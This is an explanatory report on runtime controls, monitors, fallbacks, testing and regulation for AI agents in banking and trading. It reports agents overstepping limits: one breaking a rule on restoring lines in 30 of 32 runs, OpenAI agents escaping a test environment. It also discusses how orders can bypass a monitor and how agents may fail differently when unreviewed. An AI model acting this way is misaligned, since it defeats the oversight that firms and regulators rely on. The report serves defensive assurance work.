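Stopping AI traders during a crash would remove buyers as well as sellers, so it could deepen the crash or stop it. Suppose investors are trying to sell $100 million of shares a minute and others are willing to buy $80 million. If AI accounts for $50 million on each side, switching it off leaves $50 million of sales and $30 million of purchases. The gap is still $20 million, but purchases now cover only 60% of sales instead of 80%. If AI instead accounts for $70 million of the sales and $10 million of the purchases, switching it off leaves $30 million of sales and $70 million of purchases.

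It would also leave some firms with unfinished hedges, and small investors who rely on agents might be unable to sell while professionals still could. A milder version could cap how fast AI systems trade, or let them make only trades that reduce their risk. To apply the second rule, the exchange would need to know each firm's positions in other markets.

Ross and colleagues propose that authorities audit, before a crisis, how similarly AI models behave. A supervisor could audit runtime limits in the same way. If firms reported the price falls at which their fallbacks start to sell, the supervisor could run the ten-firm calculation on real limits and ask some firms to change theirs so that the limits are further apart. It would have to keep the limits secret, because a trader who knew them could profit by pushing the price down to the next limit.

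## How could a firm show that its runtime controls work?

A supervisor that collected firms' limits would know when each fallback is supposed to start selling, but not whether it would work. Knight Capital and Citigroup both had plenty of controls, and each learned from a large loss that it lacked the one it needed. To have better grounds for confidence, a firm has to show four things:

- The rules express the limits that the firm intends.
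- Every action passes through the rules.
- The monitor keeps working when the AI fails.
- The fallback works under stress.

### The right rules, applied to every action

An agent can obey a rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 recorded runs of an AI agent that helped a phone company's simulated customers. One rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent obeyed it in all 181 runs where it applied. But in one of those runs, the agent saw that the customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and sold a top-up anyway.

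A second program, written separately from the same rule texts, agreed with the first on all 20 rules in every run. This is good evidence that the code matched the rules, but both programs would repeat any mistake in the rules themselves. Brat and Pai recommend deriving a monitor's rules from requirements that experts in the field have validated. In a trading firm, traders and risk managers could review sample orders, mark those they would stop, and compare their answers with the monitor's.

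Another of the phone company's rules forbade the agent to restore a line after seeing that the contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. When Huang replayed those 30 requests through a gate that checked for an ended contract, the gate blocked them all. But such a gate can guarantee compliance only if every request to restore a line passes through it and the contract record is up to date.

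A trading firm has to look for routes to the market that its monitor doesn't cover, such as an old password or a second brokerage account, and have testers try to use them. It can also compare the broker's list of orders with the monitor's log every day, because an order that appears only on the broker's list has bypassed the monitor. The firm has to check that its test systems are isolated too, since in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test left the environment that was supposed to contain them.

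### An assurance case for a trading agent

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. It divides one top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim should identify the model version, the tools, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk, among other things.

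For a trading agent with a loss budget of $2 million, the top claim might be:

> If version 4 of the agent holds at most $20 million of this share, it will not lose more than $2 million on the position in a market no worse than the stressed one.

The "stressed" market is the one from the earlier example, with a volatility of 4% a day, $200 million of daily trading and a price fall of at most three standard deviations. The firm could support the top claim with four smaller ones:

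| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits match the loss budget | Risk managers' calculations and hand-checked sample orders | A loss above $2 million that breaks no limit |
| Every order passes through the monitor | Attempts to bypass it; a daily comparison with the broker's records | An order missing from the monitor's log |
| The monitor works when the AI fails | Separate computers, code and price feeds; deliberately caused faults | One fault that disables or misleads both |
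| The fallback can sell the position within the budget | The cost calculation, replays and drills | A sale that costs more than calculated |

If all four hold, the top claim follows. The agent can't hold more than $20 million. The fallback starts to sell once the position has lost $0.36 million, and the exit cost and price risk of that sale come to $1.64 million.

Writing the case down also shows which claim is weakest. The firm can inspect its own network connections, but its claim about the fallback relies on the square-root law, which may not hold for a forced sale in a stressed market. Huang suggests recording each claim as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, so that readers can tell weak claims from strong ones. Evidence applies only to the setup it came from, so proof that orders can't bypass the monitor on one desk doesn't cover another desk that runs the same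 agent through a different broker.

### When two checks miss the same thing

Suppose a firm has two checks that each miss 1% of unsafe actions. If the misses are independent, 1 in 10,000 unsafe actions (0.01 × 0.01) gets past both.

Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a false price that misleads both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared cause makes both checks miss 0.1% of unsafe actions, and each check also misses 0.9% for its own reasons:

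> both miss = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

Out of a million unsafe actions, 1,081 get past both checks instead of 100. A third check with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 1,001, because the shared cause makes all three fail. If the firm kept two checks but halved the shared misses, about 581 would get through.

Checks can agree because of a shared cause that is hard to see. One monitor in Huang's study had learned to predict failure from the benchmark's scores. The monitor and the benchmark both flagged 161 runs, compared with an expected 93 if they had been independent. This agreement doesn't confirm that the monitor works, because both missed forbidden actions. Of the 30 forbidden line restorations, the benchmark had scored 22 as successes, and the monitor detected none.

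Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it isn't feasible to validate that two systems fail independently, though tests can reveal that they don't. In the example, a test with 3,000 unsafe actions would produce about three double misses with the shared cause and 0.3 without it. The test would have to include the conditions that trigger the shared cause, and the firm may not know those conditions.

### How many clean trials are enough?

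Suppose the firm wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its agent's actions are unsafe and get past the controls. If the trials produce no failures, it needs:

> *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 trials

If the firm decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 47,400 trials. The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for the system to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

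An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would finish the trials in three days, but three quiet days would provide little evidence about a crash. Trials from similar situations also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Huang's 456 runs came from 114 tasks, each repeated four times. For a rule that the agent never broke, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.66% if all the runs are treated as independent, but 2.6% if only the tasks are. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that when results vary mainly between sites, testing at more sites may be more useful than repeating the training. For a trading firm, the equivalent would be testing in more kinds of market.

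Measuring the monitor on its own is even harder. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsafe actions, the firm needs to test it on 30,000 unsafe actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 82 years to produce that many.

Firms therefore write unsafe cases themselves, but these don't count as trials in the formula, which assumes each trial is a random draw from real conditions. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is in a currency the test writers forgot, and the system always mishandles it. The system could pass 30,000 written cases and still fail ten times as often as the firm claims. Someone who writes both the rules and the expected answers is also likely to include the same misunderstanding in both. So SAGE-Fin's perfect score on its authors' 616 cases shows only that the software follows its design.

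Weighting can partly correct a set of written test cases whose mix differs from real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes sorting the cases into classes and weighting each class by its expected frequency in use. If half of the test payments go to new accounts but only 2% of real payments do, the results for new accounts are weighted to count for 2% of the total. Weighting can't account for a currency that the test cases left out, because there are no results to weight.

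Random trials can also help a firm estimate how likely it is to meet a new type of failure. A classic estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 20 types each appear exactly once in 10,000 trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new type is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that, like the betting test for lenders, remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method needs trials from real use, or a correction for a known difference between the trials and real use. It covers only new types of failure, so the firm still has to fix the ones it has found.

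A firm needs fewer trials if it understands the system well. Bloomfield and Rushby write that if the only evidence is *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. If engineers are already 95% confident that the design has no faults, the same evidence supports a forecast of about 10*n* failure-free hours. Engineers can gain that confidence in a simple monitor but not in a large neural network, so it makes sense to rest as much of the assurance case as possible on the monitor.

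### Testing the controls deliberately

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the controls respond. Testers can freeze the price feed, delay trade reports, switch off the monitor's computer, or replace the AI with a program that sends forbidden orders. If Citigroup's testers had withheld the index price, they might have discovered that the trading system would use −1 instead. But this method tests for only the faults that someone thought of, so a monitor that catches 98 of 100 injected faults may catch a much smaller share of real ones.

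The firm can also replay the recorded prices of a past crisis, such as the crash of May 2010, to see whether the monitor reacts in time. Recorded prices don't fall further when the fallback sells, so the firm has to estimate that market impact with a formula and add it. Replay also reveals little about what an agent does after an intervention. Huang's replay showed that the gate would refuse the 30 requests, but not whether the agent would then have given up or tried another route. A language model may also recognise a famous crash from its training data, so replay is a better test of the monitor and the fallback than of the AI.

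Shadow running comes closest to real conditions, because the system receives live data. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a shadow run at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers for money-laundering risks. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents. A shadow run can't test how other traders would react to a trading agent's orders, because the agent never sends them.

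After a shadow run, a firm might let the agent act with a person approving each action, then remove the approval step if nothing goes wrong. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that the agent may fail at a different rate when no one reviews its actions. Ten actions in a row without a failure also don't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

A kill-switch drill tests people as well as software. Staff can measure the time from the decision to use the switch to the last order, check with the broker that the right orders have been cancelled, and practise managing the remaining positions. The faulty agent described earlier added $5 million of exposure a second, so a switch that took three seconds instead of half a second would let it add another $12.5 million.

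A drill announced in advance does not test the hardest part, which is whether anyone would use the switch to stop trading before they understood the problem. A surprise drill with confusing symptoms would be more realistic. It is probably safer to run it on a copy of the system, because stopping live trading can leave a hedge unfinished.

A firm has to keep the results of any test it wants to use in an assurance case. Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists inconsistent testing records among the weaknesses that the British regulator found in 2025.

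### Certification by simulation

Tuan and Sanyal propose that an agent should have to pass simulated tests to be certified before a firm deploys it. Software generates the tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's rules, terms and roles. For each regulation, it creates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which the agent should refuse to break the rule. It adds cases just above and below numerical thresholds, such as a $10,000 reporting limit. A language model judges the agent's answers. An agent that passes at least 95% of the cases is "Approved", one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes fewer is "Rejected". The software that would block rejected agents has been designed but not built.

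The researchers compared four ways of generating such tests for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. On average, tests from the full ontology covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 45% for a prompt with extracts from the ontology, 41% for a plain prompt and 33.1% for tests built around invented customer types. The full ontology's result did not differ reliably from that of either prompt, so its benefit over them remains unproven. All four methods fell far short of the 95% coverage that the proposal requires for a certificate.

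The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions. The ontology-based tests included a suitable case for 55% of the faults but caught only 40% of them when run. Tests written by two other models caught 51% and 56%. Certification based on these tests could therefore miss about half of such faults. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass rate required for approval.

The study's own checks are not fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests in the main experiment and judged all the results, and the same person designed both the ontology and the list of requirements. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. The researchers disclose all of this and plan to add independent experts and other judging models.

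Even with better tests, meeting the 95% threshold would be weak evidence for an agent that handles money. Each set of tests in the study had 30 cases. If these were random draws from real use, a perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent passes at least 90% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, adds the verdict "inconclusive" for results that don't settle whether an agent meets a threshold. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials would get this verdict against an 85% threshold, because its true pass rate could be as low as 79%.

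Each certificate covers only one exact version of the agent's code, model and ontology, which may be a more useful part of the proposal. Changing any of these cancels the certificate, so a firm that updated its agent monthly would have to repeat the tests monthly.

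## What do financial regulators require while an AI system is running?

Financial regulators rely mostly on rules that apply to any technology, including the American and European rules on automated orders. Many of the newer texts that deal with AI directly are non-binding or not yet in force. Regulators don't certify AI agents in the way that Tuan and Sanyal propose.

### Which texts apply, and which are binding?

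| Text | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Covered if they do a listed task |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their main technology suppliers | Binding since January 2025 | Covered like other software |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable | Excluded |
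| US supervisory framework for AI | Examiners of national banks | Not enforceable | The main subject |
| UK model-risk principles | Banks that use approved models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectations since May 2024 | Not singled out |
| UK senior managers regime | Senior managers of financial firms | Binding | Covered through the manager responsible |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Apply in two phases, from October 2027 and October 2028 | Covered |

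The AI Act lists two high-risk uses in finance: judging whether individuals are creditworthy, unless the purpose is to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Trading, payments, investment advice and loans to companies are not on the list. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them in a law that took effect that July.

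In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language-model agent that pays invoices, or a gate that caps each of the agent's payments at $5,000. It probably does cover a monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance, because that is a statistical method.

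The British principles apply more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines models to include methods with qualitative output, such as text. It also expects banks to consider applying the principles to complex decision rules that matter to the business, which could include the rules in a monitor.

American banks can't ignore the risks of excluded systems. Under a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, banks choose suitable controls through their own risk management. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says that supervisors can still criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

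In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for the systems that the April guidance left out. It calls them "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a resource for examiners that creates no new requirements, but examiners may use it when they inspect a bank.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) also supervises American brokers, and its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. It suggested that firms consider monitoring agents' access to systems, recording their actions, limiting what they can do and deciding where a person must be involved. The report creates no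 new legal duties.

### Monitoring

The OCC's framework comes closest to describing a safety envelope for an agent. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may set testable limits for an agent, and the OCC may treat an action outside those limits as a control failure even if the result was reasonable. For example, a customer-service agent with no authority to waive fees might waive a $30 fee that the bank had charged by mistake. The customer gets the right result, but the bank still needs to find out why nothing stopped the agent.

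Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating an agent only once may not be enough when its behaviour changes with its prompts or with a supplier's updates. Under the British principles, a bank should have procedures for correcting a model's output, restricting the model's use or escalating the matter when monitoring finds a problem.

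The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Firms that use the systems will also have to monitor them. But a bank meets this monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in existing EU financial law, so the Act may add little to its daily monitoring.

DORA requires financial firms to detect unusual activity in their computer systems promptly and to set alert thresholds. Such monitoring would help detect an intruder or a crashed server, but it can miss a credit model that runs normally while wrongly refusing a thousand applicants. Neither DORA nor the AI Act sets a time limit as precise as the five seconds that European rules allow for a trading alert.

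### Logs

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and both suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. Six months is too short for a loan, because a lender that had deleted its logs couldn't check which inputs had led to later defaults. Banks must keep the logs with their other regulatory records, which are usually kept for longer. American lenders must keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision.

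The National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework for agents covers records detailed enough to reconstruct significant actions. To reconstruct a payment, a bank needs more than a list of completed payments. It also needs to know which model and instructions the agent was using, what the agent had read, which checks the payment passed and who approved it.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a more specific proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with financial firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework covers agents that start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, and it has firms record a decision before the agent carries it out. A record made at that point also includes actions that a later check blocks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions*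 (2026) stresses that SAFR is a proposal and does not set out what supervisors expect.

### The power to intervene

The AI Act's rule on human oversight uses language unusually close to that of runtime assurance. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output and bring it to a stop in "a safe state". They must also be aware of automation bias. The rule does not cover trading systems, which may have no safe state, because trading is not on the Act's high-risk list. Lenders still have to decide what a safe state means for applicants who are waiting for an answer.

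American examiners have been asking about shutdown controls since at least the spring. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June, lists kill switches and contingency plans among their questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October regulators were also asking how banks stop agents from exceeding their authority. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The OCC's framework has since made some of these questions public. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for misbehaving agents among the framework's main themes.

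According to Steptoe, the framework considers whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Knight Capital would probably have fallen short, because its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router.

### Reporting incidents

Several existing rules set deadlines for telling a regulator about a serious technology failure:

| Rule | When the first report is due |
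|---|---|
| Singapore's technology-risk notices | Within an hour of discovery |
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of learning about it |
| US rule for banks | Within 36 hours of determining that the incident is serious enough to report |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Usually within 15 days of learning about it |

The first three rules mainly concern system failures and security breaches, and an agent's mistake may not look like either. For example, an agent with valid credentials could send 300 payments to the wrong accounts while every server works normally and no intruder has broken in. The National Law Review recommends that banks write separate response plans for such cases, covering how to suspend the agent, preserve its logs and reverse its actions.

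The AI Act fills part of this gap by treating a breach of people's fundamental rights, which could include discrimination in lending, as a serious incident. Suppliers that already report other failures under equivalent EU rules will have to report only these breaches under the Act. But the reporting deadline depends on when someone notices the breach, and the lender in the earlier example needed 23 working days of data to confirm that its approval gap had widened.

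### Who is accountable?

Britain makes senior managers personally responsible. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. Many customers had lost access to their accounts in 2018 when TSB moved to a new computer system. The regulator found that he had not made sure the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready. The failure did not involve AI, but a manager who relied on a developer's assurances when letting an AI agent make payments could face a similar finding.

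It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps for a manager responsible for an AI agent. She can't read every decision or explain every output, so evidence that she took reasonable steps would probably have to come from the controls: the limits she approved, the tests she saw and how she responded to alarms. This is another reason to write an assurance case before an incident.

Other jurisdictions focus more on the board. DORA gives a firm's management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that firms in Singapore will have to keep an inventory of their AI under MAS guidelines, including the people accountable for it. The guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk.

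The controls in Singapore's guidelines that matter most for runtime assurance, those over the AI's life cycle, take effect last. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives their start date as 7 October 2028, a year after the duties on oversight and risk management. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) lists monitoring, human oversight and control of changes among the life-cycle controls.

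### When a supplier fails

Many banks will rent the models for their AI agents from an outside developer. If the developer withdraws a model or its service fails, the bank loses its primary controller without warning. It may also lose its fallback if that depends on the same developer.

Regulators agree that the firm stays responsible. According to The Business Times, a Singaporean institution that can't bring a supplier's AI within its risk appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it. DORA requires an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must let the firm leave the supplier without disrupting its business, and the firm must test it.

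A bank can also get some warning through its contract with the AI supplier. Mayer Brown advises banks to specify in that contract what an agent is authorized to do, including the exact threshold at which it must stop and ask a person. These terms make it easier for the bank to recover money after a breach, but only a technical limit would stop the agent from crossing the threshold.

A single firm can't solve the problem of many firms depending on one supplier. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, points out that apparently different suppliers can rely on the same models or infrastructure. Under DORA, EU authorities can supervise critical technology suppliers directly. The first ones they designated, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has similar powers, but its finance ministry must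 first choose the suppliers. In April 2026, the ministry told Parliament that it expected to make its first decisions that year.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

A technology-neutral rule sets the same duty however a firm makes its decisions. The American market access rule is a good example.

American banks want to keep this approach. In March, two of their associations asked federal standards officials for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance on agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). The associations also asked for example designs and a standard set of facts about each product, similar to a nutrition label.

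The OCC favors judging AI by its possible consequences. Mayer Brown quotes its example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. In that case, a rule aimed at advanced AI would put the stricter controls on the less risky system. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't want to restrict a product merely because it is new.

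In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee asked for AI-specific stress tests and for FCA guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection and senior managers' duties apply to AI. It was largely asking for clearer use of existing rules, which is compatible with keeping those rules technology-neutral.

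The Bank of England rejected the criticism in April, pointing to its scenario analysis and its simulations of herding among AI traders (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Its Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but warned that this could change rapidly. The Financial Conduct Authority had said that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. Computer Weekly reports that both authorities agreed in April to take steps in response to the committee.

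By the end of June, the Bank's position seemed less settled. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve every action an agent takes. She suggested that firms might need more sophisticated systems of governance and accountability.

The American guidance shows how hard it is to stay technology-neutral, since it sets general principles for models but excludes the newest kind. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, objects that this leaves bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves. Another, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. The OCC's later framework does not create a separate risk category for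 AI, but it is still specific to AI.

Technology-neutral rules seem to work best when they limit an outcome. For example, a cap on a broker's exposure can stay the same when an AI replaces a trader. Rules that prescribe a procedure work less well because they usually assume a particular technology. A duty to revalidate a model after a material change is clear enough for a credit scorecard with twelve inputs, but for an AI agent, someone has to decide whether a new sentence in its instructions, a new tool or a supplier's unannounced update counts as material.

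Regulators could settle such questions through guidance, without rewriting the law. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance to give on agents. American agencies have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has separately asked how to distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments in its technology inspections.

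### Could a runtime layer earn regulatory credit?

Aviation standards give engineers a formal reason to build a good monitor. Software is graded by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no safety effect). At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. At level C, tests only have to run every statement at least once. Under ARP4754, guidelines that aviation regulators accept, a designer can often develop a complex function to level C instead of level A if an independent level A function, such as a monitor, prevents its failures from becoming catastrophic.

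Even with the credit, Level C requires developers to trace their code to written requirements, which is difficult for a neural network. Brat and Pai also recommend keeping the traditional checks alongside a runtime layer.

Jones Day describes four illustrative tiers in the OCC's framework, from uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data to highly autonomous ones that could affect customers or money. Suppose an agent has access to an account with $5 million, and a gate limits its payments to $20,000 a day. If the gate works, it reduces the most the agent can lose in a day from $5 million to $20,000. A bank could reasonably argue that the gate justifies lighter checks on the agent, but the published accounts of the framework give no assurance that an examiner would agree.

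To turn this argument into a rule, a regulator would have to specify the benefit to the bank. The regulator might let the bank change the agent's model without a full revalidation, or send fewer payments to a person for approval. The bank would have to test the gate as thoroughly as a possible $5 million loss warrants, since it would now rely mainly on the gate to show that the system is safe. A lower capital requirement would be a stronger incentive, but in the EU the standard requirement for operational failures depends on the size of a bank's business, so a better gate doesn't reduce it. Supervisors can, however, demand extra capital when controls are weak.

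The regulator would also need a standard for the gate itself. SAFR covers much of what that standard would need, including what an agent may do, how a firm checks each action and what records it keeps. But SAFR sets no supervisory expectations, so a product can't pass or fail it. Someone independent of the bank and the supplier would have to test the gate, and a change to the gate or its data feeds would have to suspend the credit until they had retested the gate.

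Better public information about failures would help to set that standard. Aviation investigators publish the causes of accidents so that other designers can learn from them. Financial firms normally send their incident reports to regulators in confidence. The detailed accounts of the failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup came out through enforcement cases, about 14 months after the event for Knight Capital and two years after for Citigroup.

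Payment caps would be the easiest place to start, because a gate can enforce them exactly. Credit for a trading fallback would be much harder to justify, because its performance depends on how far prices fall and who is willing to buy. Credit for a monitor of investment advice would be even harder to justify, because regulators would first have to agree on a suitability test that software could apply.
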